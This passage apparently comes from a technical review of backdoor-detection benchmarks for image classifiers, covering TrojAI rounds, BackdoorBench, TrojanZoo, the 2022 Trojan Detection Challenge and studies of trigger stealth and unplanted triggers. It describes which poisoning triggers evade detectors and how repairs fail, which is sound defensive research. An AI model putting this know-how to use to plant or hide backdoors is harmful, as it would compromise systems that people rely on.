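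K-Arm, the patch search developed at Purdue University, saves time by searching in short steps and favoring classes whose patch is small or shrinking fast. Some randomness in the choice lets it return to classes it has passed over. In one TrojAI model, the true target's patch was larger than those of many other classes until the fifth pass, and only later stood out. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

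### How Reese and colleagues measured the effect of each factor

Scatter plots had not been very informative, so Reese and colleagues later used decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a model's properties. They trained one tree for each of the better detectors, those with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5, to predict whether the detector would judge a model correctly.

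They then measured how much each property contributed to the tree's prediction, using Shapley values. If $N$ is the set of all properties and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the tree knows only the properties in $S$, the contribution of property $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

$\phi_i$ is the change in the prediction when property $i$ is revealed, averaged over every order in which the properties could be revealed one by one. Reese and colleagues averaged the absolute value of $\phi_i$ over all models. A sensitivity of 8% therefore means that the property typically moves the predicted chance of a correct judgement by about eight percentage points, up or down. It doesn't mean that the detector's accuracy falls by eight points.

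The trees had F1 scores of 95% for Round 4 and 97% for September 2022, which Reese and colleagues take as grounds for some confidence. But they didn't limit the trees' depth, and they appear to have scored the trees on data that included their training data. A deep tree can memorise a few hundred models. A high F1 score is also easy to reach when the detector is usually right. If it is right 85% of the time, a tree that always predicted that the detector would be right would have an F1 score of 92%, provided that being right counts as the positive class.

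They acknowledge another limit themselves. The selected Round 4 properties allow for some 900 million different models, of which they analysed around 300.

### What the factors did to detection

For image classifiers, the published analysis covers Round 4 and September 2022:

| Property | Round 4 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger type | No result | Accuracy on backdoored models over 20% lower when they had no filter trigger |
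| Number of triggers | Sensitivity of 8.1% to a single trigger, for one of two teams | At most 2% |
| Share of images poisoned | Sensitivity of 8.4%, direction unclear | No separate result |
| Number of classes | Sensitivity of 5.4%, with the two teams differing in direction | 76% accuracy below 15 classes, 87% above |
| Architecture | Sensitivity of 0.5% | Low overall, but large differences for some teams |
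| Scope | No result | No result |

Trigger type had the clearest effect. Reese and colleagues conclude that filtering the whole image evades detection less well than making a small local change. This is surprising because K-Arm detected all of the patch triggers and none of the filters in the CIFAR-10 tests of FeatureRE.

The likely reason is that the TrojAI teams knew which filters to look for. NIST had named its five filters in Round 2 and released training models that contained them. A team could apply each filter to clean images and check whether the model's answers changed, without having to search for the trigger. Polygons had too many possible shapes, colours and positions to test this way. *TAD* (2021) introduces a detector for these two kinds of trigger, polygons and Instagram filters. The TrojAI result is therefore probably weak evidence of how well detectors would find filters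 that were not known in advance.

Trigger type may also be hard to separate from the number of triggers. Suppose equal numbers of backdoored models had one, two and four triggers, and NIST chose polygon or filter for each trigger by tossing a coin. Half of the single-trigger models would have no filter, compared with one in 16 of the four-trigger models. About 62% of the models without a filter would therefore have a single trigger. A decision tree might attribute the whole difference to trigger type even if the number of triggers contributed to it.

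In Round 4, the number of triggers seemed to matter, but only for the Purdue team's detectors. The selected detectors came from two teams, ten from Purdue and four from the research institute SRI. Successive versions of one team's detector are likely to share the same weaknesses.

Reese and colleagues contradict themselves on how the share of poisoned training images affects detection. They first write that backdoors became harder to detect as this share rose, but in their conclusions on the same round they list lower shares among the features that made detection hard.

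In September 2022, models with fewer than 15 classes differed from the others by 11 percentage points, with margins of error of 1.6 points for the models with fewer classes and 0.5 for the others. These margins match a calculation that treats every judgement as independent, with 96 detectors each judging 216 models. They imply that only about 29 of the models had fewer than 15 classes. If the detectors tended to fail on the same models, the margin for that group would be closer to 15 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

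Averages over teams can hide weaknesses too. Architecture had little effect overall, but detectors from one team, Perspecta-IUB, correctly classified 95% of ResNet-50 models and only 67% of MobileNet models. SRI's detectors were least accurate on the vision transformer, at 76%.

Some findings also reversed between the two rounds. Less accurate models were harder to judge in Round 4, but more accurate models were harder to judge in September 2022. Reese and colleagues wanted to run the older detectors on the newer models to see whether the detectors or the data had changed, but a software upgrade prevented this.

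Neither analysis gives detection accuracy by scope, and Reese and colleagues didn't publish that breakdown for Rounds 2 and 3, where scope was a controlled factor. Someone could still calculate it, because NIST has released the test and holdout models from both rounds. In Round 3, these include about 288 backdoored models, or 96 for each scope. That would be enough to estimate the difference in a detector's accuracy between two scopes to within about ten percentage points, if the detector is right 85% of the time.

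### Why scores stayed near 0.9

The best trigger inversion scores hardly changed over the first four rounds, although NIST meant each round to be harder than the last. The table gives the AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for the inversion methods of three teams:

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
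| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

An important reason is that the teams could adapt to every round. For each one, they received about 1,000 new labeled models that NIST had produced in the same way as the test models. The Purdue team's code release (Perspecta-PurdueRutgers) contains a separate submission for each of the four rounds, so the similar scores came from different detectors.

More training models improved detection. TopoTrigger, one of SRI's methods, searches for several different compact patches and passes their shape, colour and effect to a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training models. NIST deliberately released fewer models in later rounds, and the drop from 1,007 to 288 would lower such a method's accuracy by about five points. That may explain part of the fall to 0.86 in September 2022.

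Other detectors did better than 0.86 in that round. The 19 selected detectors from the PL-GIFT team averaged 0.96, and those from ICSI, a research institute that developed detectors based on statistics of the model's weights, averaged 0.91. Reese and colleagues explain that weight analysis is easier when all the models start from the same pretrained network. NIST took the September 2022 architectures from software libraries that also supply pretrained weights, so the round may have favoured weight analysis if NIST used those weights.

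The target of 0.345 probably also kept scores similar. Purdue's cross-entropy was slightly below it in all four rounds, at 0.30, 0.34, 0.32 and 0.32. Reese and colleagues observed that once teams had beaten a round, they turned to more experimental methods, which often did worse. Teams also had little time before the next round, with Rounds 3 and 4 announced only seven weeks apart. The scores may therefore reflect when teams stopped improving a detector more than the best results they could have achieved.

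Adversarial training may have made Round 3 easier for trigger inversion in one respect, because it removes some of the weak spots that cause false alarms. Indiana's falling scores suggest that the rounds got harder for at least one approach, though its detectors may have changed for other reasons.

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

Reese and colleagues separately tested whether detectors had overfitted to the models of their own round. In Round 4, three early submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it met the round's target.

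There was no sign that teams had extracted the test answers through repeated submissions, because test scores weren't much better than holdout scores. The Purdue team's own figures agree:

| Round | Test AUROC | Holdout AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The holdout models came from the same process as the test models, so these scores don't measure how well a detector works on a different kind of backdoor. To test that, Reese and colleagues ran each detector from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds.

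Detectors did much worse on later rounds than on their own. The best Round 2 detectors worked a little on Round 3, and those from Purdue did poorly on Round 4. None of Purdue's Round 3 detectors worked well on Round 4, although several did well on Round 2. By Round 4, Purdue had detectors that did well on Rounds 2 and 4 and passably on Round 3. SRI's Round 4 detectors did poorly on Rounds 2 and 3.

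Reese and colleagues count the Purdue team's broader detectors as a success for the programme. The detectors are a real improvement, but the team had received the training models of Rounds 2 and 3 by then. Familiar older models are easier to work on than a new kind of model, and the results of the forward tests were much less encouraging.

In June 2024 TrojAI returned to image classifiers for a round on removing backdoors. SRI trained a network on the 288 training models from September 2022 to compare a classifier's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images. Using this network to correct suspicious activity gave a Fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures), compared with 0.52 for pruning weights. The test set had only 24 models. The new training set had 287, one fewer than in September 2022, so NIST may have reused the earlier models.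 If it did, SRI's network was not tested on unfamiliar models.

The forward test from Round 2 to Round 3 is the most informative. NIST kept the trigger types, scopes and class counts the same and added only adversarial training, yet detectors that had done well on Round 2 generalized only slightly to Round 3. The classifiers' training method therefore had a large effect on detection.

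## What attack-and-defence suites and contests cover

Suite builders collect other researchers' published attacks and defences, rewrite them to run in one codebase, and test the attacks against the defences under the same conditions. They therefore inherit most of their choices of trigger, scope and classes from the original attacks, whereas NIST planned its own for TrojAI.

### TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench

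*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an early suite, combined eight attacks with 14 defences. BackdoorBench followed in 2022 with eight attacks and nine defences, and Wu and colleagues expanded it to 20 attacks and 32 defences in the 2024 version.

| | TrojanZoo | BackdoorBench (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs, ten ImageNet classes, 20 people's faces | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs, TinyImageNet |
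| Trigger families | Patches, some semi-transparent, and a reflection | 7 local and 13 whole-image triggers |
| Scope | Universal | Not classified; one attack, TaCT, is class-specific |
| Class mapping | All-to-one | Mostly one target; one attack, Marksman, can aim at any class |
| Poisoning rates | Varied, but with no fixed list | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% |

TrojanZoo's training objective sets both scope and mapping by sending triggered images from the whole training set to a single class $t$. Wu and colleagues classify their attacks by the trigger's visibility, coverage and variation between images, and by whether the poisoned images keep their true labels, but not by scope. TaCT, the attack from *Demon in the Variant*, uses cover images.

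The main BackdoorBench comparison pairs 12 of the attacks with 16 defences, using four datasets, four architectures and five poisoning rates. A full set would have 15,360 combinations, but Wu and colleagues report 11,492. Some combinations are impossible. For example, three defences need batch normalisation layers, which two architectures don't have.

They score repairs with a "defence effectiveness rate",

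$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}})+1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ are the drops in attack success rate and clean accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Suppose a repair takes an attack success rate of 95% to zero but halves a clean accuracy of 92%. Its DER is about 0.75, while TrojAI's Fidelity would be 0.5. DER is therefore more forgiving of damage to the model, and a score of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds.

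Pang and colleagues also varied the triggers and found that opacity mattered more than size. Enlarging a patch from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels on CIFAR-10 raised most attacks' success by less than ten points, but success fell sharply once the patch was more than 60% transparent. Size had the largest effect in the 2023 sweep of patch settings, but that sweep used patches 4% to 8% as wide as the image. Pang and colleagues' patches were 6% to 16% as wide, so most of them were probably already big enough. Shape also mattered, since scattering nine trigger pixels at random instead of arranging them in a square raised the success of the BadNets attack from 72.4% to 97.6%.

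### When the ranking of defences changes

A suite can show whether the best defence against one trigger is also the best against another, and in TrojanZoo it often wasn't. The table compares two defences that alter each image before the model classifies it. Down-upsampling shrinks the image and enlarges it again, which blurs fine detail. Manifold projection passes the image through a network trained to reproduce ordinary images.

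| Trigger | Success without a defence | Reduction by down-upsampling | Reduction by manifold projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 99.8% | 5.4 points | 78.6 points |
| Randomly placed patch | 96.7% | 67.8 points | 11.0 points |

The figures are averages over ten models, with standard deviations of at most about 14 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Manifold projection lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points, compared with about four for down-upsampling. However, Pang and colleagues confined even the reflection to a 3×3 square in at least some of their tests. The reversal may therefore come from how the trigger is drawn and placed, rather than from the difference between a patch and a true whole-image change.

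BackdoorBench compares the families more directly. Most defences scored well against the BadNets patch, but the blended trigger remained difficult on all four datasets. One reason may be that the two backdoors develop differently during training. Wu and colleagues found that networks usually fit triggered images faster than clean ones, a pattern some defences rely on, but fit images with the small BadNets patch more slowly than clean ones. They suggest that the random cropping and shifting used in training disturbs such a small trigger.

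Changing the poisoning rate can also reverse a result. A higher rate usually made backdoors harder to remove for defences that filter out poisoned images. But with four defences that retrain the model on clean data, the attack's success after the repair first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues explain this with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a rate of 5%, the backdoored model correctly classified 99% of the clean retraining images, so retraining changed it little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and retraining changed it a lot.

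The accuracy drop in that example probably has a simpler cause. A clean-label attack poisons only images of the target class, and each CIFAR-10 class makes up exactly 10% of the training set. At the higher rate, every training image of the target class carries the trigger, so the network trains on no clean images of that class. Misclassifying about 70% of clean target-class images would be enough to lower accuracy from 99% to 92%. A 10% poisoning rate can therefore mean something very different for clean-label and dirty-label attacks.

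### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge planted the backdoors themselves for the three tasks in the table below. They divided the networks equally among MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. For detection and target prediction, half of the backdoors used a patch of random pixels, and the other half blended a random pattern into the whole image. Every backdoor was all-to-one, with a random target class.

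| Task | Triggers | Labelled networks for training | Winning score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor | Patches and whole-image patterns | 1,000 | AUROC of 99.98% | 50% for guessing |
| Name the target class | Patches and whole-image patterns | 500 | 98.6% correct | 55.7% for Neural Cleanse, about 6% for guessing |
| Mark the patch | Patches only | 500 | 28.4% overlap | 6.6% for Neural Cleanse |

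An overlap of 28.4% is better than it may sound, because a predicted square of the right size scores only about 29% if it is off by a third of its width both horizontally and vertically. The score also depends heavily on the benchmark. Pang and colleagues used the same measure in TrojanZoo, where Neural Cleanse reached 55% on BadNets patches. However, they counted only models in which it had detected the backdoor, and their models weren't designed to be hard to inspect.

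The entrants' training networks came from the same process as the test networks, so the near-perfect detection score is little evidence of how well detection works on unfamiliar triggers. The contest also cannot separate the effect of the dataset from that of the architecture, because it used plain convolutional networks for MNIST, wide residual networks for the two CIFAR datasets, and vision transformers for traffic signs.

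Another track asked entrants to plant backdoors that were harder to detect.

Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, count 18 teams in the detection track but only five in the track for naming targets and marking patches. They suspect that detection drew more teams because it is simpler or because more methods apply to it. With so few teams in the second track, the winning overlap is weak evidence of how well the task could be done. A 2023 contest on removing backdoors from image classifiers drew 44 teams.

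### What 183 defence papers tested

The 2025 review by Abad and colleagues covers 183 defence papers, almost all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. The defences were most often tested against BadNets and the blended attack, and the five most common attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet-1K. The review's conclusion says that 73% used "only" MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this is doubtful because papers typically used three datasets. The usual poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. Only nine papers measured how well the trigger was hidden.

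Abad and colleagues define source-specific attacks but don't count how many defences were tested against them. In their own experiments, they use BadNets, blending, WaNet and two optimised perturbations, AdvDoor and Narcissus, but don't compare scopes.

Those experiments do show how much the other settings matter. The next table gives the average attack success rate on CIFAR-100 at four poisoning rates, after four defences. Metasift is designed to pick out a clean part of the training set, and Spectral Signatures removes images that cause unusual activity inside the model. NAD retrains the finished model on clean data, and PDB plants a second, protective backdoor during training.

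| Defence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |

Metasift has the lowest rate of the four methods at 0.5% poisoning and the second highest at 20%. The methods that select training images get worse as poisoning increases, while the other two mostly get better, which fits the BackdoorBench results. Part of the increase may come from the attacks, some of which barely work when little of the data is poisoned.

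The dataset had an even larger effect. On CIFAR-100, Metasift reduced clean accuracy to only about 12%. On ImageNet-1K, it was the only defence that worked, with a clean accuracy of about 71% and an attack success rate below 1%. Abad and colleagues ran each defence with its default settings, so some of the failures could be due to poor tuning. They also repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 at a rate of 0.5%. For more than half of the defences, the attack success rate varied considerably between runs, so a small difference between two defences in a single run is weak evidence that one is better.

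Trigger type also affected how well defences worked on CIFAR-100. NAD and PDB cut the success of local or additive triggers to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against Narcissus, the defences that removed the backdoor most thoroughly also cut clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace offered the best compromise, with an attack success rate of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%. Narcissus is also a clean-label attack, so the trigger's appearance may not be the only reason for the difference.

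Some of the ImageNet figures are misleading on their own. NAD probably reduced every model to giving a single answer, which happened to be the target class in about half of them. Its average attack success rate was 50% at most poisoning rates, which alone would suggest a partial repair, but the rate was also 50% for models with no poison. Clean accuracy was 0.1% in every case, the same as for a model that gives one answer to every image when there are 1,000 classes.

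### Triggers that look invisible

Researchers often call a trigger stealthy because people can't see it. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, tested whether such triggers are also hard to notice inside the model. They compared ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and measured three kinds of "footprint":

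- The input footprint is how much the trigger changes the image.
- The feature footprint is how clearly the model's internal activity separates triggered images from ordinary ones.
- The parameter footprint is how far the backdoor depends on a few unusually sensitive or influential parts of the network.

The table gives average percentile ranks for seven of the attacks, where 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest. BppAttack reduces the number of colours in the image. DFST is the sunset attack by Cheng and colleagues. Adap-Patch was designed to hide in the features, and Grond in the parameters.

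| Attack | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

BppAttack changed the images least, but its parameter footprint was about as large as that of an obvious BadNets patch. Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, the within-dataset correlation between input and parameter measures averaged −0.28, so there was a slight tendency for backdoors with fainter triggers to be less well hidden in the parameters.

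One of the new parameter measures probably exaggerates this tendency. It divides a backdoored network's reaction to the trigger by a clean network's reaction. A clean network hardly reacts to a faint trigger, so the ratio will be large for almost any faint trigger that works. But BppAttack also scores high on a measure that avoids this problem by using only the weights. This second measure estimates how strongly the network's most sensitive channel could amplify a change in its input. With 5% of the images poisoned, it was 55% to 89% higher in the backdoored network than in a clean one on all four datasets, though Tajalli and colleagues caution that it varies considerably between training runs.

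DFST shows the limits of the input measures. Its sunset trigger changes almost every pixel, so it gets a high score, although a person might find the picture natural. The trigger's feature footprint is also large, even though Cheng and colleagues retrained their models to remove the cues that scanners use.

A small footprint can also mean that the attack failed. BppAttack left only faint traces in the TinyImageNet features at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but it worked on less than 5% of the images. Leaving out attacks with a success rate below 60% didn't change which attack had the smallest footprint in each space, though only two of Adap-Patch's eight settings passed that threshold.

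A large footprint means that the backdoor leaves traces even when the picture looks untouched. A defender couldn't necessarily find the backdoor, though, because nearly all the measures require the trigger or the poisoned images.

All the main experiments used class 0 as the target. Tajalli and colleagues checked this choice by retraining four attacks on CIFAR-10 with class 1 or 2 as the target. Clean accuracy and attack success changed by less than one percentage point, and the attacks ranked in exactly the same order on three of the six measures they rechecked. This suggests that the choice of target matters little on CIFAR-10, but it is weak evidence about datasets with many similar classes.

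Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the blended attack succeeded 88.6% of the time in this study with only 0.3% of the images poisoned. In the 2025 review, its success rate averaged 51% on the same architecture and dataset, mostly with a higher share of images poisoned. The two teams must have implemented it differently, perhaps with a different picture or blending strength.

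### Common and rare combinations

The next table shows where each combination of trigger family, scope and mapping appears, including TrojAI and the ImageNet benchmark.

| Trigger family | Universal, one target | Class-specific | Several targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | All the suites, the 2022 challenge, TrojAI, the ImageNet benchmark | TrojAI, two ImageNet triggers, TaCT in BackdoorBench | TrojAI models with several triggers |
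| Whole-image change | BackdoorBench, the 2022 challenge, TrojAI, the ImageNet benchmark | TrojAI's filters, two ImageNet styles | Marksman in BackdoorBench |
| Natural feature | The ImageNet benchmark | None | None |

Most of the backdoors are universal with one target, and the trigger is usually a patch or a blended picture. Natural features are missing from the suites partly because of how the software works. In BackdoorBench, a user adds a data-poisoning trigger by writing a function that alters an image, and the program chooses which images to poison. A natural feature, such as a fork already in the photograph, doesn't fit this design because no function adds it. Wu and colleagues also exclude multi-step attacks that depend on someone else's algorithm, and a natural-feature attack usually needs an object detector to find its images.

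Class-specific backdoors would be much easier to add, because TaCT's cover images should work the same way with warps, filters and blended pictures. None of the suites compares the same trigger in both scopes or deliberately chooses source and target classes that look alike.

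## Whether the planted trigger is the only right answer

A builder who plants a smiley knows one pattern that makes the network label an image "bullfrog", but not all of them. A plain yellow disc might have the same effect, as might some pattern that already worked before the poisoning. A benchmark that accepts only the smiley would mark both answers wrong. It also uses the smiley as a stand-in for the flaws that networks acquire by accident, which may be harder to find.

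### Other triggers for a planted backdoor

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, tried to control backdoored classifiers without knowing the trigger or seeing the training data. They made a version of each classifier that resists small changes to the image and looked at the larger changes that still fooled it. The changed images contained conspicuous blotches, mostly in the trigger's colours. A person chose a blotch and made a 30×30 patch by cropping it or by filling a square with one of its colours.

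The table shows attack success rates on ImageNet photographs from two or five classes. Hidden-trigger and clean-label attacks both poison the data without visibly false labels.

| Attack | Classes | Planted patch | Handmade patch | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 20.4% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
| Hidden-trigger | 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 14.9% |
| Hidden-trigger | 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
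| Clean-label | 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 8.2% |
| Clean-label | 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

The handmade patches beat the planted one every time, but some of the planted backdoors were weak, and for at least one classifier the table gives the best of several handmade patches. It is more important that such different patches worked at all. Even when the planted patch was black and white, like the pandas in the photographs, two noisy crops that looked nothing like it worked 83% and 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the planted patch.

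Sun and colleagues also made patches for clean classifiers, but these caused few errors. In a small study, five people with no experience of backdoors used the method on 50 classifiers from TrojAI's trial round and correctly judged 89% of them as backdoored or clean. Their patches worked 97% of the time on backdoored classifiers and 6% on clean ones. So the patches seem to work on backdoored classifiers because of the poisoning, and not just because neural networks are generally vulnerable to well-chosen patches.

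Sun and colleagues conclude that a poisoned classifier has no secret backdoor, because anyone with access to the model can find a trigger that works. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a theoretical exception, in which a malicious trainer can slightly alter any input to change the model's answer, but only with a secret key. The benchmarks covered here use ordinary poisoning, so the results of Sun and colleagues are more relevant to them.

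In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues make a similar claim about blended patterns, warps and Input-Aware triggers as well as patches. They compared a network's internal activity on clean and triggered images to get a "backdoor direction". They searched for small changes to each image that moved the network's activity in this direction and made it choose the target class. These changes worked on 92% to 100% of images on CIFAR-10 and 63% to 99% on TinyImageNet.

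On CIFAR-10, two repair methods cut the original triggers' success rate to between 8% and 21%, but newly computed changes still worked 63% to 87% of the time. Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs removed the trigger but not the backdoor.

This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because Abad and colleagues computed a separate change for every image, and ordinary networks are also easy to fool this way. They tested the planted triggers on clean models but report no such test of their own search. A standard search that ignored the backdoor direction did about as well in many settings, with 97% to 99% success for three of the four trigger types on CIFAR-10 under the tightest limit they report. Their formal definition doesn't help either. At one point it makes the "backdoor region" include all internal activity that the network assigns to the target class, so genuine photographs of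 planes would lie in the backdoor region of a network whose target is "plane".

### What this means for scoring

Suppose a tool examines the five-class BadNets model and returns the handmade patch, a square of plain colour that works 89% of the time. The tool has found something true about the network, but if the score depends on overlap with the true mask, it could get zero for putting the patch in the wrong corner. If people have to recognise the planted pattern among eight options, the patch will hardly help them.

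A benchmark could instead score a proposed trigger $T'$ by how much better it works on the backdoored model than on a clean one:

$$\Pr[\hat y_{\text{backdoored}}(T'(x))=t]-\Pr[\hat y_{\text{clean}}(T'(x))=t].$$

The patches from the small study would score 97 − 6 = 91 points. A change that fools every network equally well would score zero, which is why the clean model matters. But this score doesn't measure whether anyone understands the trigger, so it can't replace the human trials of Casper and colleagues. Someone who learns that blue squares cause the error knows less than someone who learns that a particular logo causes it, even if both can set off the backdoor.

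Patterns other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor. This problem is best documented for patches, which are also the only triggers for which mask overlap is used. Mazeika and colleagues reduced it in their contest by training the networks to ignore wrong patterns. Natural-feature triggers probably have the same problem, because the objects that usually surround those features can also become triggers.

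Scope probably matters too, but there is little evidence. Sun and colleagues tested their patches on 20 polygon-triggered classifiers from each early TrojAI round. The patches worked 99% of the time in the trial round, 95% in Round 1, 88% in Round 2 and 82% in Round 3. NIST introduced triggers with only one or two source classes in Round 2, which may explain part of the fall, but Sun and colleagues don't give results by scope. Cover images don't necessarily teach a network to ignore patches that resemble the trigger.

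### Triggers in models that nobody poisoned

Many clean networks have weaknesses that look like backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 ordinary models from the internet, 40 of them image classifiers, and found at least one such weakness in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused the model to assign 94% of the 50,000 validation photographs to a single class.

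An unplanted trigger counted only if it was no larger than a planted trigger of the same kind, or no further from the original image by a measure suited to that kind. The next table shows the success of universal triggers on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes per model, and each figure is the average of the models' best results.

| Kind of trigger | Average success on clean models |
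|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% |
| Faint noise, as in attacks that hide a text | 95.5% |
| Restyling of the whole image, as in DFST | 89.8% |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Blended pattern | 86.4% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Input-Aware marks | 57.7% |
| WaNet warp | 31.5% |

Not all of these are flaws. If half of a picture shows a plane, "plane" is a reasonable answer. The test images also included the target class, so a trigger that did nothing would score about 10%. The patch result is still striking, and it seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that their patches hardly affected clean classifiers. This is probably because Tao and colleagues optimised every pixel, while Sun and colleagues used crops and plain colours. A few precise patterns may fool a clean network, whereas a poisoned one also responds to crude imitations.

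Unplanted triggers found on three of the models also worked on others with different architectures, in most cases more than 70% of the time. Tao and colleagues therefore think much of the problem comes from the training data.

Each of these triggers can cause a false alarm on a detection benchmark. A scanner that reports one has found a real way to fool the model, but the benchmark labels that model clean. Neural Cleanse found 24 of these triggers, ABS 53 and a third scanner 65, all patches. The search by Tao and colleagues found 315, including those in language and software models.

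Patches, faint noise and blended patterns are the most affected, and warps the least. Tao and colleagues searched for both universal and class-specific triggers, but not for natural objects. Accidental class-specific triggers should be at least as common as universal ones, because a trigger that works on nearly all images also works on most single classes.

A builder could make a network less vulnerable to unplanted patches before planting a trigger. Tao and colleagues retrained a classifier against such patches, which reduced the patches' success rate from 95% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points. They didn't test whether this protection survives later poisoning.

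### How TrojAI tried to separate them

TrojAI distinguished backdoors from similar weaknesses by their origin. Someone trains a backdoor into a network, whereas an adversarial example is an input designed afterwards to fool the finished network. A detector examines only the finished network, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors and adversarial examples behave very similarly. NIST therefore tried to make backdoors easier to distinguish by requiring the models to reach a minimum accuracy, so that detectors wouldn't flag ordinary errors as backdoors, and by using adversarial training from Round 3. The research teams still had to add their own filters to reduce false alarms.

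To see what caused the remaining false alarms, testers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory selected the clean models that at most half of the teams had judged correctly. These were 7 of 50 in Round 1, 2 of 72 in Round 2, 11 of 144 in Round 3, 6 of 144 in Round 4 and 1 of 108 in September 2022. The testers compared the properties of these models with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size.

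In Round 4, the only property that stood out was that most of the misjudged models had received the strongest adversarial training, which was meant to make such mistakes rarer. This is weak evidence, because it concerns six models and the testers checked many properties. At a 95% threshold, one property in 20 would stand out by chance.

The second study tested the September 2022 models more directly. For both clean and backdoored models, the testers optimised patches that made the models classify traffic signs from one randomly chosen class as another. They tried three patch sizes, placed the patches either on the sign or in the background, and subjected them to the same simulated rain and fog as the training images. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as NIST's own polygons did.

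Large patches worked on nearly all models, and small background patches usually worked less than 20% of the time. Patches generally worked about as well on clean models as on backdoored ones, except that small or medium patches on the sign worked unusually well on a group of backdoored models.

Many of those patches were rediscoveries of the planted backdoor. Among the small patches with a success rate above 80%, 73% led to the planted target class if the source class had a trigger, compared with 18% if it didn't. Most of the rediscovered polygons also looked like the originals. But one patch on the sign reproduced the effect of a colour filter, so a trigger from one family can have a working substitute in another. That substitute would count as a wrong answer on a benchmark that scored the trigger's type.

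When the rediscovered triggers were excluded, clean and backdoored models gave similar results, and the small patches apparently never worked more than 80% of the time. (The sentence in the TrojAI report that gives this limit seems to be missing a "not".) Planted triggers worked almost every time. Plain black patches, random noise and unfamiliar signs did worse than optimised patches, so covering part of the sign doesn't explain why the optimised patches worked.

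Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses didn't distort TrojAI's scores. That may be right for the September 2022 round, but most detectors misjudged only one clean model in that round, so there was little distortion to find. Round 1 would have been a better test, because most detectors misjudged 14% of its clean models. The study also covers only patches. The testers left out filters because most teams had other ways to detect them.

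### Accidental cues in aerial photographs

The same testers looked for a natural equivalent of the fork trigger. Their example is a classifier that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. If a military base has a pitch, the classifier may label the base a school, and someone could build a pitch there to cause this error. In the terms used for planted backdoors, this flaw is class-specific.

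To measure such flaws, they compared error rates within one class. Let $M$ be 1 if the model makes a mistake and 0 otherwise, $Y$ the true class and $Z$ some property of the photograph that shouldn't matter. The effect of changing $Z$ from $z'$ to $z$ is

$$\Pr[M=1\mid Z=z,\,Y=y]-\Pr[M=1\mid Z=z',\,Y=y].$$

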